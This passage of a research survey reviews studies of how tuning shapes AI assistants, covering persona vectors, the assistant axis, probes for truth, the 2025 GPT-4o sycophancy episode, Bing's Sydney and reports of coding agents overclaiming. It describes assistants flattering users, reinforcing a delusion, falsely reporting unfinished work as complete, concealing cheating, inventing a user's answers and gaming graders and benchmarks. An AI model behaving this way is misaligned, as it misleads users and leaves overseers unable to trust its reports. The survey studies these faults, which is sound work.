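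In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Bill Yuchen Lin, Ravichander and colleagues directly compared the token probabilities of a base model and its tuned version. They had the tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, write answers, then gave the base model the same text up to each token and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

| Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Share of tokens |
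|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Lower | 7.8% |

The tokens in the last row were mostly greetings, linking words and disclaimers, and they became rarer later in the answer. The researchers then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with an instruction and three example answers. In the researchers' evaluation, strong base models given this prompt did about as well as versions tuned by supervised training or RLHF.

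These results suggest that base models could already write most of what assistants write. They are weaker evidence about honesty, because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun. In a 100-token answer, about eight tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and one of them may determine the whole answer. If a user asks about a fare to Lisbon, the tuned model may begin with a price or with a statement that it cannot look up fares. The base model would probably continue either opening. Changing 8% of tokens could therefore greatly change how often the model invents fares.

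Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training with automatic checkers made models more likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first attempt, but that base models solved more problems than the trained models when both were allowed many attempts. This suggests that the training mainly made models more likely to give answers they could already reach. However, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that models trained for much longer solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt.

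*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites two studies that disagree in a similar way. One found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. The other found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles appeared to gain abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect that the idea that tuning only draws out existing abilities will become less accurate as developers scale up tuning.

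### Persona vectors

At each token, every layer of a network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that a particular direction in this space often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (not the Chen of the Codex paper), extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The work came from Anthropic's fellows programme and used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For sycophancy, another model wrote pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for flattery and the other for frankness, along with questions to test them on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting vector as a difference in means:

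$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over answers that do or do not show the trait. Researchers can then steer the model by adding $\alpha v$ to its activations as it writes. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter users more. Across different prompts, the activations just before an answer predicted how strongly the answer would show a trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. Further training on flawed data also shifted the models' activations along the trait vectors, and larger shifts went with larger changes in behaviour, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

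Researchers have found internal features that respond to sycophantic humans in ordinary text, and adding these features to an assistant's activations makes the assistant sycophantic too. Marks and colleagues see this work by other researchers as evidence that tuning reuses what the model learned about people. On this view, an assistant that flatters users is still imitating an author, but now one who flatters.

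The sycophancy vector comes from answers the model wrote when told to flatter, so it may partly represent a gushing style. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claims, agreeing with true ones, and praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken each direction with little effect on the others. A developer who monitors only for effusive praise may therefore miss a polite answer that repeats the user's mistake.

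### The assistant axis

If traits have directions, whole characters may have positions in a space. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls this a persona space, in which a combination of persona vectors specifies the model's general dispositions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped such a space in three larger open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and had each character answer the same 240 questions under five instructions. Another model checked whether the answers stayed in character. The researchers then averaged the activations for each character and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation.

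The direction of greatest variation was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers, consultants and the model's ordinary assistant were at the other. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average activation across the characters.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

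Lu and colleagues then applied the axis from tuned models to two base models. When the models completed an opening such as "My job is to", steering them towards the assistant end made them describe the speaker more often as a therapist or consultant and less often as someone with a religious purpose. Steering also produced more descriptions of the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. The assistant thus seems to draw on helpful people the base model had already learned to imitate. They also found almost the same main directions in Gemma's base model as in the tuned one, using text the tuned model had written. This shows that the base model represents the differences between the characters in that text, but not that it would write them the same way.

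The researchers tested whether a model stays in character by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tuned models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

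In one conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of machine mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had by then drifted far from the assistant end, told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." Lu and colleagues call this sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs. When they replayed the conversation and prevented the drift, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion.

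They prevented it with "activation capping", which changes the activations $h$ only when their position along the axis falls below a chosen minimum, $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position along it. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$, which raises the position to 5. On prompts that used a harmful character to get around the model's safeguards, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings, so this figure may be somewhat optimistic.

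The conversation about the machine mind suggests that some flattery comes from losing the assistant character, and that making the character more stable should reduce it. But the assistants that gave up correct answers in Sharma's tests were doing ordinary question answering, which kept models near the assistant end in Lu's experiments. Capping might do little for that kind of sycophancy, since a model can be agreeable while staying in the assistant character. Lu and colleagues could test this by running the question-answering tests with and without capping. Their study used simulated users and open models without reasoning training, and included no frontier models.

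### The persona selection model and its critics

The persona selection model generalises these findings. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the kind of character who would write the answer it contains.

This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, some also began to express a wish to harm people. A character who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious. If the user requests insecure code in the training examples, the same code no longer suggests malice, and the broader misbehaviour does not appear.

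The theory also suggests how training might make an assistant insincere. If a developer keeps an assistant's instructions secret by training it to claim that it doesn't know them, the assistant should become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should not have this effect. Similarly, if labelers reward confidently invented fares, the model may learn to play someone who invents facts in general.

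A commenter on the essay *The persona selection model* objected that most of the evidence would have fitted the theory whatever the results had been. For example, most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could equally have "predicted" that training on it would not make a model malicious. The reply was that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, and that what matters is whether malicious behaviour rose above the original model's rate. The commenter found it harder to explain away the finding that models trained to use nineteenth-century bird names also began to answer other questions as if they lived in that century. The commenter also asked for predictions made in advance, which is still a reasonable request.

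Marks and colleagues also report evidence that a tuned model does more than predict what the assistant character would say. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished message in which a user promised it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so tuning had affected more than the assistant's replies. The model may have given the user some of the assistant's traits, or the network itself may have acquired preferences.

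A well-known drawing illustrates the second possibility. Lambert recounts in his course on RLHF that in December 2022 a Twitter user drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, and its tuned version as the same monster holding up a small smiling mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. They are unsure which is closer to the truth.

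They also describe a possibility in between, where a simple mechanism chooses among characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob for those questions. Bob would sincerely say he didn't know, although the network contained the answer. This would be insincere imitation without a lying character, so a detector trained on lying characters might miss it.

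Other critics doubt that the theory will hold as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that the training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so training on programming and mathematics would have to extend the character beyond anything the model had read about. A reader replied that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist as the model became more capable. Another critic, in the discussion of Marks's essay, thought that heavy reinforcement learning would erase the distinction between the model and the Assistant.

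### How a probe reads an answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for a representation of truth, they give the network statements they know to be true or false, record its activations $h$ at one layer, and fit

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. The network itself does not change. The researchers then test the probe on new statements, often reporting the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

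*Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes to detect emotion in text and obtained the same AUROC on base models as on tuned ones, although tuning had rearranged how the models represented emotion. This supports the claim that tuning reuses existing representations, but it does not show how the models use them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe can recover the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob and applied them to prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. In terms of the diamond-in-the-vault example, these probes behaved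 more like direct translators than human simulators. But the researchers had trained the errors into models that otherwise gave correct answers, and recovering knowledge from such models is easier than finding knowledge that a model never expresses.

A probe that finds the true answer does not prove that the model believes it. A base model has to represent what many kinds of people would write, so the probe may have found what a textbook would say, which matches the truth on most of the questions used to train the probe. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompts, and methods meant to find the model's knowledge without labelled answers often found that opinion instead.

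The network may also never use the information that a probe finds. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief: it should be accurate, logically coherent, consistent across subjects and used by the model. A probe's score on a test set directly measures only accuracy. To check whether the model uses the representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answers change too.

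### When the user's opinion overrides the answer

The clearest early evidence of an overridden answer came from untuned models. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave base models prompts with correct or incorrect examples, much as Codex's developers had done with code. They applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to read off an answer at each layer. The early layers were about as accurate after incorrect examples as after correct ones, and a gap in accuracy appeared in later layers. Part of this gap came from components that copied the wrong answers in the prompt. Removing five of them from one model reduced the gap by more than a third on average.

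*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), by Keyu Wang and colleagues, found a similar pattern in tuned models. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong opinion, and the shift towards the user's option appeared mainly in the later layers. To check that the internal changes affected the answer, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. An opinion phrased as "I believe" moved the models more than a report of someone else's belief. Claims of expertise made almost no difference, which conflicts with Yao's finding that a professor's claim moved models further than an unreliable stranger's.

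This looks more like insincerity than a changed answer alone does, because the model seems to prepare the correct answer before giving the user's. But an early layer may favour the correct option only because the network has not yet processed the user's statement, in which case the later layers are revising an unfinished calculation. A model that sensibly deferred to a better-informed user would show the same pattern.

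A stronger test would check whether the correct answer is still present in the last layers and still affects other behaviour. Suppose a user insists that an expired passport is valid for a trip to Lisbon, and the model agrees. If it then includes a passport renewal in the travel plan, it is still using the fact that the passport has expired. If the plan leaves out the renewal, the user's claim may have replaced the correct answer throughout.

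Probes may also miss models that mislead people. A deception probe largely failed to detect the misleading models that Wen and colleagues trained. Those models may not have represented their arguments as deceptive, or the probe may not have been sensitive to this kind of deception. A probe might also miss the change in the network that switches from Alice to Bob. One reader of Marks's essay suggested training a probe on a dishonest Alice and checking whether it detects the switch.

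## What deployed assistants have shown

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the internals of the assistants they sell, so evidence about those products comes mostly from what users notice and what developers publish. This evidence can show that a fault persists in everyday use, but it is less useful for identifying causes, because outsiders cannot repeat the training with one part removed.

### Sydney and the case for blaming imitation

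In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations with some users, the chatbot became moody and called itself Sydney. It picked fights, and insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It told Kevin Roose, a journalist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. Transcripts published by users document the behaviour.

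The cause is much less certain. Byrnes states that Sydney was trained by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. Gwern had suggested this in February 2023. Because the chatbot behaved so differently from ChatGPT, he guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing ran on GPT-4, but it did not publish how it trained the chatbot, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The reasoning also becomes circular if Sydney's behaviour is used first as evidence that it had no reinforcement learning and then as an example of how models behave without it.

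Sydney's behavior looks more like bad imitation than flattery. When Roose said that he was happily married, the chatbot contradicted him. A labeler is unlikely to have rewarded that, but quarrels and declarations of love are common in novels and web forums. The chatbot was capable of better, since it answered ordinary questions sensibly in short conversations. But a model partway through reinforcement learning might have behaved the same way. Roose had also asked it to describe its "shadow self", which gave it a dramatic text to continue. In Lu's experiments, long emotional conversations moved even fully tuned models away from the assistant character.

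### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure was in the other direction, towards pleasing users too much. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

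OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

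A new signal can do this without making the old one worse. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.3 and 0.7.

| Weight of users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The flattering answer wins once the thumbs count for more than a third of the total, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common.

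OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly. The first describes feedback from the buttons as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the second calls the reward signal an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback less directly. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, one of InstructGPT's developers, who took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. He thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

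Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on sets of questions and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran safety tests, which focused on malicious users, and an A/B test with a small number of real users. The new version did well on the test questions, and the users liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

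Those signals were not fully independent of the model's training. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the trial partly measured the approval that the new reward had trained the model to obtain. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial even if its advice had not improved.

The new signal, the change in behaviour and the rollback are documented. OpenAI inferred that the signal helped cause the change in behaviour, and called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison that removed the update's changes one at a time. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

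If OpenAI is right, the primary reward had restrained flattery, and flattery increased when users' own reactions gained influence, so the episode is not evidence against every kind of human feedback. ChatGPT's users grade answers to their own questions, whereas InstructGPT's labelers graded answers to other people's. OpenAI had also noticed that many more users were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Shapira and colleagues would predict more sycophancy from such graders.

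OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including deception, block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that turns out badly, but it would not reveal flattery that the user never recognises.

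### Greenblatt's report on Claude

By 2026 many people were using assistants as agents, which carry out long tasks by editing files and running commands. The user often sees only the agent's final report. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes what he found when he relied on such reports from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but reported the whole task as finished. Its reports often contained long lists of accomplishments and checkmarks. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where omissions weren't immediately obvious.

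In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one task and work on another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not test the result, and it described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

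Other cases followed the same pattern. A model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages but reported that the job was done. Another had to merge several attempts at raising a score and describe how they differed. The model did not mention that one attempt involved blatant cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combined result. It acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic measure of success, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

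These admissions are the best evidence that the reports were insincere rather than mistaken, because a plain question was enough to get an accurate answer. The MASK benchmark uses the same comparison. But a pointed question may also make the model check its work for the first time, or suggest which answer the user expects. When Greenblatt once asked for a review that would look for issues, the model repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at, though he wasn't hinting at any.

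He calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has performed well, across many kinds of task and possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes more from a jumble of habits that worked in training than from a deliberate plan. He thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model may get more reward by leaving out a difficult part without saying so than by attempting it and visibly failing.

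This explanation is a guess based on behaviour, and Greenblatt mentions other possible influences. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before the limit on how much text it could read at once. Earlier training may have cut off runs that went past the limit, or penalized length. Opus 4.6 could read five times as much and left far fewer tasks grossly incomplete. Some failures may also have come from limited ability.

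His evidence is mostly personal experience, and he used the models in an unusual way. He gave them very hard tasks that were difficult to check, and often let them work for long periods without supervision. He expected much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Some people had also told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

Greenblatt also writes that he had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly, clearly and in an obviously intentional way, though one of his own examples comes close. He required models to output a sentence saying they had completed a checklist before they could stop. They sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist, which he calls "clearly a lie". Presumably he did not think the intent was obvious.

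A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of the problems. But the first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer too, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. By tailoring instructions and checks to each problem, he resolved about 80% of one problem and half of a related one.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks that will be as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar faults were very likely to persist in areas where even experts disagree about what good work is.

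### People, AI judges and automatic checkers

Training on human preferences, the 2022 method, explains only part of this behavior. It can teach a model to please people, as GPT-4o shows most clearly. But Greenblatt disliked overselling and gave the models strong instructions not to stop early, and they often didn't follow them, so trying to please the current user is a poor explanation.

Training with an AI judge could produce such behaviour more easily. A judge that reads a long report against a list of criteria may reward checkmarks and confident summaries. The models Greenblatt used as reviewers accepted some misleading write-ups, and Byrnes cites Greenblatt's report as an example of a model that has learned to trick AI judges. However, Greenblatt does not say whether the graders in training were people or models, and a hurried person might be just as easy to fool.

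An automatic checker rewards whatever passes, without reading the model's report, so it is more likely to teach a model to alter tests or look for the answer key than to flatter a reader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face were trying to game an automatic evaluator.

Checkers may still cause false reports indirectly. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that handled tasks in business software by writing code and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. It once made up a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be kept in the fridge. Mistakes in the code produced error messages, but bad business decisions usually did not. The paper suggests that training on tests had taught the agent to treat a task as finished once its code ran. If so, its false reports were sincere mistakes, but the paper does not test this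 explanation.

The effects of a checker can also appear in ordinary use, because when a user judges an agent's work only by its score, pleasing the user is nearly the same task as satisfying a checker. In *Chasing the Public Score*, users repeatedly pressed coding agents for a higher score on a file that contained the correct labels. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds.

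### What developers' own tests found

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of new models, were more favourable than Greenblatt's experience. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that followed Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the company's best-aligned so far but, like Opus 4.6, could take concerning actions to get round obstacles. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rated that model's behaviour slightly below Mythos Preview's and about level with that of Opus 4.8, another recent model. Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

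Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the same system card, reports that Fable 5, a closely related model, gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. If the tests resemble real work, that is a large reduction in the fault Greenblatt described.

Greenblatt doubted that they would. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had behaved worse than their cards led him to expect. He attributed the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measures, and he did not rule out commercial bias. He also observed that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability. A fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, so a falling rate of misbehaviour may only mean that the tests no longer reach that limit. He had not used Mythos Preview, but he noted from its card that it still cheated on about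 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to.

Anthropic also published unfavourable findings. *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo*, a forum post, points to ten pages in the Opus 4.7 system card on Mythos Preview's misbehaviour and describes them as similar in spirit to Greenblatt's report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults found in coding. The developers and their critic therefore agree that the fault exists and differ mainly over how common it is.

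### Checks since April 2026

Greenblatt's forecasts run until April 2027, so nobody can score them yet, but several groups have since looked for the behaviour in newer models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example for security flaws in a billing service, and to describe how they had chosen what to review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the log of its actions.

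In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read from every file. The measure was lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. Among these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled the reader, as these results from 100 runs each show:

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
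|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

This is better evidence than an anecdote, because the log records what each agent did and the test doesn't require guessing its intent. The prompts did not push the agents to deceive anyone, and most of the models ran in the same software that customers use. But the researchers supplied the tasks, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were not tested. The results show that overselling persisted in the models of mid-2026, but not whether it had become rarer since April.

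Records of real use suggest a lower rate of serious cases. Greenblatt's report prompted the research lab Transluce to examine 8,600 coding sessions, most of which were not staged tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset, and a second model challenged each severe verdict. In one session, a broken tool for interviewing the user returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions, and the user later asked where they had come from.

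The 1.8% and 80% figures are compatible. Transluce counted only severe cases, those with blatant conduct or serious consequences, as a share of all sessions. Smyth counted every misleading report as a share of incomplete reviews. Ordinary sessions also include many short tasks with a person watching, where Greenblatt had expected less trouble. Transluce warns against using its figures to compare models because the models worked on different tasks.

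When coding agents report their work inaccurately, they usually overstate their success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it found in real conversations as overstated success. It also cites a larger analysis of developers' sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment. That analysis counted only problems that developers had objected to, so it missed any false reports they believed. The share could also have grown because other problems became rarer.

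### Behaviour when a score is in sight

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on its tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. This puzzled nostalgebraist, who used Sol almost every day and could not recall seeing it cheat. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), he suggests that models learn to pursue a score when a task looks like a training exercise or a benchmark, and otherwise behave more like ordinary assistants.

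He offers this as an untested hypothesis, with some informal support from his own work. When he gave a model a numerical score to raise, it exploited weaknesses in the measure. When the score came from an AI judge, he could remove the number and use the judge's criteria in the prompt to describe what he wanted. He liked those results much better, though the judge might have scored them slightly lower.

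He also distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new evidence, from reflexes, which do not. He classes the faults in Greenblatt's report as reflexes. Opus would readily agree that a user disliked overselling and then oversell again, which a model trying to please that user would be unlikely to do. On this view, the model is repeating behavior that satisfied a grader during training, rather than imitating a human author or flattering the user.

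A researcher whose work nostalgebraist had criticised objected in the comments that nostalgebraist's experience was unrepresentative and that models fairly often cheat in everyday coding. The researcher also pointed to an experiment in which models adapted to what they believed a grader wanted. Nostalgebraist agreed that models do this in some contexts and said he was asking which ones. The researcher also doubted that Sol's skill at software design had simply carried over from automatically checked tasks, since developers probably use model graders for design too.

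Another reader proposed the simpler explanation that supervision may matter more than the presence of a score, since graded tasks usually involve long runs without supervision, while everyday use involves frequent corrections. This would also explain why Greenblatt saw so much more misbehaviour than most users do. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same tasks with and without a visible score, and with and without regular check-ins from a person. If a visible score led to more cheating even when the check-ins stayed the same, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation.

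## Trials of tuned models as parts of a larger question-answering system

An assistant that overstates its work usually misleads one user, but in a tree like HCH it would also mislead the nodes above it. Since 2021, researchers have built several small systems in which tuned models act as nodes in such a tree or check one another's answers.

### Summarizing a book from the bottom up

OpenAI researchers built an early one to summarize novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used GPT-3 models that could read only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. The system works as follows:

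1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many of its earlier summaries as will fit, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The model summarizes those summaries in turn, usually over two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

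A single model performs the task at every node. Labelers first wrote summaries for it to imitate. They then compared pairs of its summaries at individual nodes, and OpenAI used the comparisons for RLHF, as it later did with InstructGPT. The method saved a great deal of labour, because a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as the task at a single node.

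The model learned by imitation only in the first stage. After that, it was rewarded for writing summaries that labelers preferred, and above the lowest level, labelers judged its summaries with the help of ones it had already written. This is approval-based amplification, except that a fixed program decides how to split the task. Collecting comparisons also made better use of labelers' time than collecting demonstrations alone. In a test on single passages, a model trained with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and labelers made comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations.

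In the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. They then rated summaries of the books from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the model's average was well below that of human-written summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance, but the model summarized this as a proposal of marriage. At the next level, the model received the summary without the passage, so it had little chance of correcting the mistake. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so a summary that repeated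 the false proposal would have counted as accurate.

Wu and colleagues wanted labelers to consult the original book when summaries were confusing, but their models could not read enough text for this. The guidelines called for doubts to appear in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". These marks help when the model is uncertain, but they do not flag passages it misreads with high confidence.

Each node also received a separate reward, so the model got no extra penalty for a bad summary of chapter 2 that spoiled the summary of the book. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on its first branch, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One likely difficulty is that every round of training changes the summaries passed to the higher nodes, so their inputs always differ from those used in training.

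### Ought's case for supervising the steps

Two researchers at Ought, the non-profit that had run experiments with trees of people, responded differently to the weakness of human graders, arguing in a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, that people should check how a system reaches its answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) restates the argument. Rewarding results works when people can easily recognise a good result. But the quality of a long-range forecast depends on its evidence and assumptions, and a model trained on people's reactions to forecasts may learn to produce ones that only look systematic. If people approve each step, and no step is rewarded for making the final answer look good, training gives the model less incentive to produce misleading steps.

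Ought tried this in Elicit, its research assistant. A developer wrote a simple chain of model calls, ran it on questions with known answers, found the step that had failed and improved it or split it further. Accuracy rose on every task:

| Task | Original program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Describe how well participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% |
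| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The test sets were small, with 20 to 135 answers each. The questions were answered by text-davinci-002, which had learned only by imitation. On some steps, plain instructions worked less well than a prompt written as an excerpt from a nonexistent textbook. Even with a tuned model, developers therefore sometimes got better results by writing prompts as if by an imagined author. However, Reppert and colleagues did not test such prompts systematically, and they expected later models to need them less.

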